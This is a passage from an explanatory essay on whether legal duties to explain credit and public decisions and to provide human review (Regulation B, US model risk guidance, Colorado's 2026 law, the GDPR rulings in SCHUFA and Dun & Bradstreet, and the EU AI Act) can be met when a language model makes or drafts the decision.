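# Whether explanation and human oversight requirements fit generative AI in finance and law

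## What explanation and human review were designed for

Organisations that make serious decisions about people often have two legal duties. An explanation duty requires them to give reasons for the decision. For example, a lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must tell that person why. A human review duty requires them to ensure that a person can check or change the decision. In the European Union, for example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a machine has made alone.

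Legislators and supervisors designed explanation and human review requirements for loan officers, points tables and statistical models. Banks, insurers, public bodies and courts now have to fit these requirements to generative systems. A generative system is a language model with its prompts, retrieved documents, tools and surrounding software, and it produces text or actions. An agent is a generative system that carries out several steps and acts on other systems.

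### What the duties are for

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to prohibit discrimination in lending, and two years later it required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the Senate's rationale for this requirement in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a case about a refused car loan. The Senate reasoned that lenders who knew they had to explain their decisions would find it harder to discriminate. Rejected applicants would also learn where their credit fell short and have a chance to correct any wrong information the lender had relied on.

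The Fifth Circuit held that GMAC's reason for refusing Terry Fischl a car loan was too vague to help him improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. In 1980 Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner who earned about $4,000 a month, asked GMAC for $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. GMAC refused him in a form letter on the ground that "credit references are insufficient". Its credit supervisor had thought Fischl's credit history too short and too thin, with no record of monthly payments near the size the car would require. The credit report wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as a past one, and a Sears account in good standing as only an inquiry. GMAC had relied on that report, but it marked the part of the letter about outside information "disclosure inapplicable".

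GMAC did not use a scoring model in this case. A credit supervisor made the decision and his superior approved it, yet the applicant still had no useful explanation. Human review lets an organisation check its own decisions, while an explanation lets someone outside check them, so a lender can satisfy either duty without satisfying the other.

Supervisors, too, generally expect firms to be able to explain the models behind critical activities, according to *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). Supervisors can then judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firm to account. An examiner mostly needs to know how the model works in general, while a refused borrower needs to know why it gave one particular output, so a good answer to the examiner may be no use to the borrower.

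Human review is meant partly to catch errors, since a person may know something that the machine's inputs leave out or notice that an input is wrong. It is also meant to ensure that an identifiable person answers for the result. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), a summary of 54 responses from British firms, trade bodies and others, records both ideas. Some respondents valued a human in the loop, a person who must approve each output before it takes effect, as a guard against relying too heavily on AI. Respondents also thought AI risks were sufficiently covered by existing governance, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which named executives answer for parts of a firm. Regulated firms have an interest in saying that they need no new rules, so this is weak evidence that the existing rules suffice. Some respondents also doubted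 that firms had the skills for the oversight required.

### A scorecard and its reviewer

The duties to explain decisions and provide human review both fit a credit scorecard well. A scorecard awards points for facts about an applicant and adds up the points. A hypothetical scorecard has a maximum of 680 points and a cut-off of 600. An applicant loses 45 points for heavy use of her credit cards, 35 for a late payment and 20 for a short credit history, and gets full marks on everything else. She scores 580, so the lender refuses her.

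The lender must now name its principal reasons, the main factors behind the refusal. It can read them off the table in order of points lost: card use, late payment and length of history. This explanation is faithful, meaning it gives the factors that actually determined the output. It is also useful to her, because removing any one of the three deductions would have raised her score to 600 or above.

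The lender still has to choose how to select its reasons for a refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule about refusals, describes two acceptable methods. Both measure how far an applicant fell below an average rather than below the maximum. One uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use a different method if it produces substantially similar results.

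Suppose applicants who score exactly 600 lose, on average, 30 points for card use, 10 for late payments, 15 for short history and 25 elsewhere. Compared with them, our applicant loses 15 more points on card use, 25 more on late payments and 5 more on history. Late payment now ranks first. Her letter would still list the same three factors, but a lender that gave only one reason would give a different one.

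The duty is modest. According to the CFPB, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats four as the maximum, which is stricter than the commentary, but it also finds the term "principal reason" ambiguous enough to allow several kinds of factor list. The lender may not, however, leave out a factor that was a principal reason or name one that it never scored.

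Now add a human reviewer. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, describes banks that set a band around the cut-off and send applications within it to an analyst. If our lender's band runs from 570 to 630, the applicant's file lands on somebody's desk. That person can do quite a lot with it:

- compare the late payment with the credit report and ask whether it is really hers
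- add up the points again
- ask whether the bank built this scorecard for this sort of loan (the OCC doubted the safety of scoring $1 million loans with a model made for small-business loans under $250,000)
- bring in facts that the scorecard lacks, such as large deposits at the bank or good collateral

A reviewer who then approves the loan overrides the score, and the bank can check the reviewer's judgment. The OCC defined the low-side override rate as the share of applicants scoring below the cut-off who are approved anyway. If 1,000 people score under 600 and reviewers approve 50 of them, the rate is 5%. The bank tracks how those 50 loans perform, although their quality may take 18 to 24 months to show. The OCC wanted banks to sort overrides by reason (bank policy, extra information or "gut feeling") and to phase out those that did not prove effective. Its examiners also checked for discrimination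 by comparing applicants who had received an override with similar applicants from protected groups who had not.

The reasons in the refusal letter depend on how the decision was made, so the lender knows where to find them. If the score decided the application, the CFPB requires reasons from the scorecard. If the application passed scoring but a person refused it, the reasons must come from what that person actually reviewed. For an application in the grey band, they must come from both the scorecard and the person's review.

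### Machine learning and the approximate list

Statistical machine learning models do not assign a fixed number of points to each input. A gradient-boosted credit model, for example, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. The effects of inputs are even harder to separate in deep neural networks. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, these networks have so many parameters interacting in non-linear ways that nobody can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs.

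Suppose a model gives an applicant a score of 580 and a reference applicant, who passed, a score of 640. The two differ only in card use and length of history. Changing only the reference applicant's card use to match the other applicant's lowers the score by 20 points, and changing only the history lowers it by 10. Changing both lowers it by 60, because the model treats heavy card use as much worse when the history is short. This makes it difficult to divide the 60 points between the two factors, because the result depends on which we change first. Card use accounts for 20 points if we change it first and 50 if we change it second, with history accounting for the rest.

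The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders. Card use gets (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 points and history gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25. The shares add up to the 60-point gap, and the lender again has a ranked list.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the best-known of these methods. It assigns each input a share of the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output over a background population. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies a simpler related method, Baseline Shapley, to credit refusals. Baseline Shapley compares the applicant with a single reference point, as in the example above, so a lender only has to run the model on inputs that combine the applicant's values with the reference point's, and doesn't have to average over a population as SHAP does.

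LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's weights show which inputs matter most for this applicant and very similar ones. Unlike Shapley shares, these weights need not add up to the score.

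These methods gave lenders back an approximate version of the old list. Its accuracy depends on choices that the mathematics does not determine. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that shares can add up exactly to the gap even if the lender compared the applicant with the wrong people. In the invented case, a reference applicant who also had a short history would score 630, and the entire remaining gap of 50 would then be attributed to card use. The same paper notes that a lender cannot tell from a large share for a group of revolving credit fields whether to write "high utilization", "high balance" or "low limit" in the letter.

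Tests of whether the list is faithful can disagree, so testing does not remove the problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them. The sufficiency test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still supports its original output. The comprehensiveness test deletes those inputs and checks whether that support falls. If a model reads card use from two overlapping fields and the explanation names only one, the explanation may pass the first test, because that field is enough to sustain the refusal, but fail the second, because the other field is still there when the named one is deleted. The third test, infidelity, measures how well the shares predict changes in the score when the inputs are perturbed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three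 tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also examine a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons by Baseline Shapley, and find that the setting of a refusal letter justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others unresolved.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that small changes in the data can produce very different explanations, and that a misleading explanation can look plausible. A lender might reply, with some justification, that these objections are not fatal, because the inputs are still a fixed set of named columns and an unaltered model returns the same score for the same applicant. The lender can rerun the model thousands of times with one column changed.

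### How a language model produces a decision letter

Suppose the bank instead gives the application to a language model, with instructions to apply the lending policy and write to the customer. The software combines the instructions, policy excerpts, application form, bank statements and customer's covering letter into one long text, then splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

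If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "decline" and 0.2 to "approve" after the words "we have decided to", most runs on the same file will produce a refusal and some will produce an approval. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain that the next word is drawn at random from the likely candidates, so the output may vary even when the input does not, and an unlikely draw can lead to a false statement. A bank can reduce the variation by always taking the most probable token, but this does not supply a list of the factors behind the decision.

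Once the model has written "decline" in the letter, it generates the reasons in the same way, by producing words that are probable given the text so far, including the refusal. It doesn't look up what made "decline" more likely than "approve", because it keeps no record of this that a person could read. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning is also sampled text. It may well match what determined the decision, but this has to be tested by experiment.

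The input also makes a language model's decisions hard to explain. A scorecard has no column for a remark about a divorce in a covering letter, so it cannot react to one. A language model may react to that remark, to the order of the documents or to the applicant's writing style, and nobody specified in advance what can affect its output. Attribution methods can still assign shares of influence to words or passages, although the results need separate testing, but a share assigned to a word such as "since" does not by itself amount to a principal reason.

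Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own language models, and that vendors may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it. Respondents to the Bank of England had already complained in 2023 that AI vendors do not always provide enough information for effective governance. Vendors can also update their models, so a bank that tested its letters in March may be sending letters from a different model in June. Existing guidance left it unclear what counts as a change to an AI model.

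| | Points scorecard | Language model that writes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A fixed list of named facts | Free text, with instructions and retrieved documents |
| Route to the result | Adds points and compares the sum with a cut-off | Samples one token after another |
| Same file, second run | Same score | Wording may differ, and sometimes the result |
| Where the reasons come from | Points lost on each factor | More text from the same sampling |
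| What a reviewer can redo by hand | Every input and the whole sum | The facts cited, but not the calculation |
| What can change it | A new scorecard or cut-off | A new model version, prompt or document |

The difficulties in the table depend on how the language model is used. If a scorecard makes the decision and the language model only words the letter, the true reasons exist outside the model and a reviewer can compare the letter with them. The difficulties begin when the outcome depends on the model's own interpretation of the file. They are milder when the model summarises the file for a person who then decides, because that person may never see what the summary left out.

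### American guidance on models, 1997 to 2011

US bank supervisors wrote their guidance for systems like the scorecard. The OCC (1997) issued its bulletin in response to problems examiners had found in banks: staff lacked the training to monitor a scorecard, records were too poor to track its performance, scorecards were used for products or regions they weren't developed for, and there were too many overrides. The bulletin told managers to understand their models thoroughly, use them for their intended purpose and revalidate them regularly.

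Revalidation meant comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers did. In the OCC's worked example, a scorecard's development data contain 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, but later borrowers with that score produce only 30. The scorecard still ranks applicants correctly, so it remains a valid predictor of relative risk, but the rate of bad loans at that score has roughly doubled. A bank can detect this without examining how the model works internally. Revalidation is an early form of outcome testing, which judges a system by its results on known or sampled cases.

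The OCC issued further guidance on validation in 2000. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued the broader *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of its covering letter. It shaped model risk management, a bank's procedures for documenting, validating and monitoring its models, for the next fifteen years. Validation had three elements. Outcomes analysis compared a model's outputs with actual events, ongoing monitoring checked that the model still suited the bank's products, customers and markets, and evaluation of conceptual soundness assessed whether the methods and variables in the model's design had evidence behind them and agreed with published research and sound industry practice.

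A competent analyst can judge whether a scorecard is conceptually sound. She can explain why card use is in the table, find the data behind its 45 points and argue that it should get 30. The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to document each model in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates, and to validate purchased models as well as their own. Both demands are much harder to meet for a bank that rents a language model.

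The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the full document behind the letter, has "effective challenge" as its guiding principle. This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The guidance ties effective challenge to incentives, competence and influence. Challengers need some distance from the developers, enough technical skill to follow the model, and enough standing in the bank for their objections to lead to action. The agencies did not expect a model's users to fill this role unaided, noting that users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour. Effective challenge was therefore a form of human review applied to the model, and it did not require anyone to approve each score.

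The wording of the 2011 text also fits a decision letter badly. The Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as something that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative or based on expert judgement, but the output had to be a number. A system that estimates the probability of default from a loan file would qualify, but one that writes a refusal from the same file arguably would not. The agencies added in a footnote that approaches outside the definition should also have rigorous controls.

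Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites industry feedback and OCC commentary that the guidance had in practice become more prescriptive than its drafters intended, especially at community banks. On 17 April 2026 the OCC (2026) announced that it was rescinding the 1997 bulletin and the 2011 guidance and replacing them with a new interagency text that excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope.

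## What laws, guidance and court rulings require

US bank supervisors left generative systems out of their model guidance in April 2026, but they could not change the statutes that entitle people to reasons or to a human decision. These statutes, and the rules and rulings that interpret them, differ in what an organisation must explain, whom it must explain it to, and what its staff must be able to do with a machine's output. A bank could let a language model make the decision and still meet some of these requirements, but to meet others it would need evidence about the model that is hard to get.

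### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or fell short of the passing score is not enough. According to the CFPB, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If the age of an applicant's car counted against them, the lender must name that factor, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to their credit.

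The duty to explain adverse action also covers existing customers. The CFPB defines adverse action to include closing an account, refusing a request for a higher credit limit, and worsening a customer's terms without doing the same to substantially the whole class of accounts. A bank that lets an AI agent lower card limits would therefore generally owe each affected customer an explanation, with exceptions such as customers currently in default.

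Regulation B does not require a human to take part in credit decisions. It covers "all methods of credit evaluation" (CFPB, 2014), whether a person judges the application or a system scores it, but a language model fits neither category well. To qualify as statistically sound, a scoring system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and the lender must validate it and periodically revalidate it. The CFPB classes every other way of evaluating applicants as a "judgmental system", so a general-purpose language model that reads a file and refuses the loan is one by default. Yet the commentary on judgmental systems ties the reasons for a refusal to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, and no person makes the decision in this case.

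A court would probably not excuse a lender on that ground, because the rule about factors actually considered applies to every lender. The wording causes more trouble when a loan officer signs off on the model's recommendation. Suppose the model reads forty pages of bank statements and writes half a page recommending refusal, and the officer reads the half page and agrees. On a literal reading, the lender could list the factors on the half page, since those are what the officer reviewed. The letter would then accurately describe what the officer read but might still be wrong about why the model recommended refusal.

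The classification also affects how a lender may use age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as age does not count against elderly applicants. In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness". If the form given to a language model includes a date of birth, the lender would struggle to show that the model used it only for that purpose. Removing the date first would be safer, although other details in the file may reveal the applicant's age.

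The CFPB addressed opaque models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the agency concluded that lenders may not base credit decisions on algorithms too complex to yield specific reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, it noted that after-the-fact explanation methods, a group that includes SHAP and LIME, only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

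The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses vague reasons for refusing or cutting credit. The agency's sample form includes "insufficient credit references", which is close to what GMAC wrote to Terry Fischl, but a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references". If a lender used an algorithm and refused someone because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the requirement. A lender that cut a credit line because of where the customer shops would probably have to give details such as the type of establishment or goods, since "purchasing history" would be too broad. This standard is awkward for lenders that use a language model, because the model can easily produce a vague phrase like "unstable financial behaviour". The lender would have to find out which transactions the phrase refers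 to and whether they affected the outcome.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. It announced the withdrawal of many documents at once in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that withdrawal "is not necessarily final", though the CFPB decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

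Lenders' obligations changed less than the withdrawal of the circulars suggests. The circulars never bound lenders; the CFPB described them as general statements of policy. The ban on ticking the nearest available box and the example about bank references both survive because they come from an appendix to Regulation B. The withdrawal removed the warning about validating approximations, the examples about professions and shopping, and the explicit statement that opacity is no defence. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the regulation itself.

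Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 for removing or narrowing three other protections in Regulation B.

If a language model makes the credit decision, rather than only writing the refusal letter, the lender needs grounds to believe that the factors in the letter caused the refusal. Regulation B doesn't specify what kind of evidence would be enough.

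### Bank guidance on models since April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, covers what a bank should know about its own models and gives customers no right to an explanation. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The three agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that are not based on such theories. Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are novel and rapidly evolving.

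Because the definition still requires numerical output, as it did in 2011, a language model that only writes refusal letters would arguably have been outside the guidance even without the footnote. The footnote matters for a language model that reads a loan file and estimates the probability of default at 7%, because it excludes that model but not a gradient-boosted model that produces the same estimate.

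Combined systems are harder to classify. Suppose a language model reads bank statements and labels income as regular or irregular, and a conventional statistical model uses that label to estimate default. The statistical model is in scope, but the agencies do not explain how to treat the language model that supplies one of its inputs. A careful bank would test the language model anyway, because the agencies treat input quality as part of testing the statistical model.

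Banks still have to control the systems that the agencies left out of the guidance, and footnote 3 leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its general risk management and governance. Supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The exclusion also matters less than it might, because the guidance is weak even for the models it covers. According to the Federal Reserve, it sets no enforceable standards, supervisors will not criticise banks for failing to follow it, and it is mainly relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. Its twelve pages of advice are for conventional models, and only one sentence addresses generative ones.

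The agencies have also relaxed what they expect a bank to understand. They still include conceptual soundness in validation, but now accept that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than examining the theory behind it. They kept effective challenge as the human check on a model. A bank could choose to treat a generative system in much the same way, by stating its purpose, testing it against known cases and monitoring it after release.

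In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In September state regulators separately described how examiners may assess such systems, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

### Colorado's definition of human review

Federal credit law does not require human review, but Colorado will from 1 January 2027, and, unusually, its law defines the term. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to automated technology that materially influences decisions in lending, insurance, employment, housing, health care, education and essential government services. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the bill replaces the state's 2024 law on high-risk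 AI.

"Meaningful human review" needs a designated person with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors that generated it

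A reviewer who reads only the model's half-page summary would fail Colorado's requirement on primary evidence, at least if the bank statements were available. The requirement to understand the principal factors is harder to meet with a generative system. A bank can give its reviewer a scorecard's deductions, but if a language model made the assessment, the bank must establish what the principal factors were before the review can qualify. Colorado's review duty therefore in effect includes a duty to explain the assessment.

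The consumer gets a less detailed explanation. Within thirty days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. The customer also gets instructions for requesting her personal data and correcting errors in it. This is less direct than the summary in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), which says banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. Neither the description nor the data has to show which factor counted most. Regulation B requires lenders to provide that information, and a Regulation B notice can also serve as the Colorado notice if it contains everything Colorado requires.

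An organisation using a generative system could meet these notice requirements fairly easily, because they cover facts that it and its vendor already have. Colorado also requires developers to tell their customers about material updates, which helps a bank whose vendor replaces the model between March and June.

The Act has wide gaps, however. Consumers can have a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. A language model that condenses a loan file may therefore fall outside the law, although an omission from its summary could change the outcome. The exclusion does not cover a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision, so whether the Act applies to a slanted summary will depend largely on whether the summary counts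 as an inference. The attorney general enforces the Act, and consumers cannot sue under it.

Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules on when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so they apply to automated decisions about existing accounts.

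### Credit scores under the GDPR

European data protection law gives people rights against organisations in any sector that process their data. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about her and get meaningful information about "the logic involved". Under Article 22, the organisation may fully automate a significant decision about her only if this is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it or she explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

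In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied a score on a person whom a lender then refused. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling closed an apparent gap in Article 22 when one company produces a score and another acts on it. Before the ruling, the lender could reply that its staff took the decision, and the credit bureau could reply that it had decided nothing.

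The Court was ruling on a numerical probability, so applying *SCHUFA* to written recommendations would extend the ruling, but the reasoning carries over easily. If a language model recommends refusing a loan and loan officers almost always agree, the recommendation may be the decision. In that case, a bank could not avoid Article 22 by pointing to the officer's signature. Before the ruling, the EU's data protection authorities had advised in joint guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. They did not specify how high the rate of agreement must be before review counts as a token gesture.

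In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court interpreted the phrase "the logic involved". A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Providing the algorithm or a description of every step would not meet that requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs her right of access against the company's interests.

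A bank could try to give that kind of answer for a language model by running the same file many times, then again with one fact changed. In an invented example, the model refuses the applicant in 18 of 20 runs when her monthly income is €2,000 and in 4 of 20 when it is €2,600. The bank could truthfully tell her that a higher income would probably have changed the result. But the Court asked for the procedure "actually applied", and the bank would find it harder to show that income was the reason for her refusal in the single run that produced it. The bank could easily supply general information about the prompt and the kinds of data used, but that probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

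### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, adds duties for uses that legislators classed as high-risk. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding eligibility for public benefits, and helping judges to research and apply the law. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, but some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

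Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. The article provides nothing for the customer. A bank that deploys a language model can easily read its output but may be unable to tell what a recommendation is based on.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Depending on the risk, a human on the loop, who watches the system run and can step in, may be enough,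 so Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. A provider could easily give an agent a stop button and an override, but Article 14 contains no test of whether the overseer would notice in time that she ought to use them.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This seems similar to a Regulation B letter with an account of the system's role added, but legislators did not define "main elements". Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR may be the main source of that right for a fully automated refusal. Article 86 adds more where a person took the final decision with the system's help.

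If a bank rents a general-purpose AI system and uses it for a high-risk purpose that the provider did not intend, such as assessing creditworthiness, Article 25 of the EU AI Act treats the bank as the provider. The bank must then meet the design requirements of Articles 13 and 14, even though it did not build the underlying language model and probably cannot inspect it.

These requirements do not bind lenders yet. They were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The start date for Article 86 is less clear because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements but depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

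### Human involvement in the United Kingdom, and a wider definition in Canada

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and then loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations make most significant decisions solely by machine, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender could in principle let a language model refuse loans if it provided these safeguards, but a reviewer who cannot tell why the model refused a loan may be unable to help the customer much.

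A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it required organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. It also gave ministers power to specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify. Until ministers use that power, a bank whose officers approve a model's drafts has to judge for itself whether their approval is enough. The bank has some incentive to decide that it is, because the safeguards then do not apply.

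Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, defines a model in its Guideline E-23 as something that processes input data to generate results. The definition expressly includes AI and machine learning methods, and the results need not be numbers. A language model that writes a credit assessment would therefore seem to count as a model in Canada, whereas the US agencies have excluded it from their guidance on models.

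The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) wrote in July that Canadian banks and insurers had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. That may overstate what the supervisor wants, because its expectations, including those about explainability, depend on the model's risk. As with SR 26-2, the explanation is for the institution and its supervisor, and a customer who is refused cannot demand it.

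### Reasons from courts and public bodies

Duties on public bodies and judges to give reasons are much older than credit scoring. English common law has no general duty for public bodies to give reasons, but the House of Lords held in *Doody* (1994) that fairness can require them, as it did for prisoners serving life sentences. When the duty applies, the reasons can be brief, but *South Bucks v Porter* (2004), a planning case, requires them to be intelligible and to show how the decision-maker resolved the principal issues in dispute. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to briefly state their grounds when they deny a written application. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an official who ends someone's welfare payments must state the reasons and the evidence relied on.

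Unlike a lender, who names the factors that led to a credit refusal, a judge justifies a result by reference to evidence and law, so that the losing party can decide whether to appeal and a higher court can check the reasoning. A language model is well suited to writing this kind of text. If a tribunal member reads the evidence, reaches a view and uses a model to improve the draft, the duty to give reasons causes little difficulty.

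The difficulty arises if the model suggests the outcome and then supplies the justification. Courts sometimes ask whether the stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that it was contrived. English courts are also wary of late reasons. In *Ermakov* (1996), the Court of Appeal refused to let a council replace the reasons in its decision letter with different ones once the applicant had gone to court. If a public body asks a language model after the event why it recommended refusing a benefit, the answer will be newly generated text, and a court might well give it little weight.

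Public law also assumes that the official or judge with the power to make a decision actually made it. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for material issued in their name, including anything an AI tool helped produce. It does not specify how much of the file a judge must have read before issuing a judgment.

### Where the texts agree and differ

| Text | What the organisation must explain | To whom | What a person must be able to do |
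|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Principal reasons for one adverse decision | Applicant or customer | No human role required |
| SR 26-2 (not generative AI) | How a model works and performs | The bank's own reviewers and managers | Challenge the model and get it changed |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The decision and the system's role in it | Consumer | Examine primary evidence; approve, modify or override |
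| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Person affected, on request | Intervene and reconsider |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | How to interpret and use the system | Deployer | Understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected, on request | No separate requirement |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information about the automated decision | Person affected | Take a meaningful part, or intervene afterwards |
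| Canada, E-23 | How a model works, in proportion to its risk | Institution and supervisor | Oversee the model |
| Public-law duty | Why the case came out as it did | Parties and reviewing court | Make the decision |

None of these texts lets an organisation disclaim responsibility because a machine produced the output. They differ mainly over whether the organisation must account for an individual decision or understand the system in general. Regulation B, the GDPR rulings and public law concern individual decisions. Their requirements are the hardest to meet with a generative system, because the organisation must connect its stated reasons to a particular output. SR 26-2, Article 13 and the Canadian guideline concern the system as a whole, which an organisation can partly understand through testing and documentation.

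The explanation and human oversight duties also depend on each other, though they are worded separately. In Colorado, a reviewer who cannot learn the principal factors behind an output cannot give a qualifying review. In the EU, a lack of meaningful review can trigger the duty to explain. If a lender's staff merely follow a score, the score itself counts as an automated decision under *SCHUFA*, and the person affected can then demand the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

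What counts as adequate review is the least developed part of the law. Colorado comes closest to defining it, but it is unclear how a bank there would prove that its reviewers do not default to the output. If reviewers approve all 1,000 recommendations they receive, the model may be very good, or they may not be checking the recommendations. No text in the table sets a minimum time per file, a maximum caseload or a share of planted errors that a reviewer must catch.

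## Arguments for and against carrying the two duties over

The law can impose duties on an organisation that don't suit the system it uses. Some critics think lawmakers require more explanation from machines than from people, and others think human review does harm by making bad systems look safe. Most of these arguments predate language models and concern software that scores or classifies, so they need checking against systems that write text or take actions.

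### Whether generative systems fall outside the duties

A bank's lawyer might argue that it is a category mistake to apply the old duties to generative systems:

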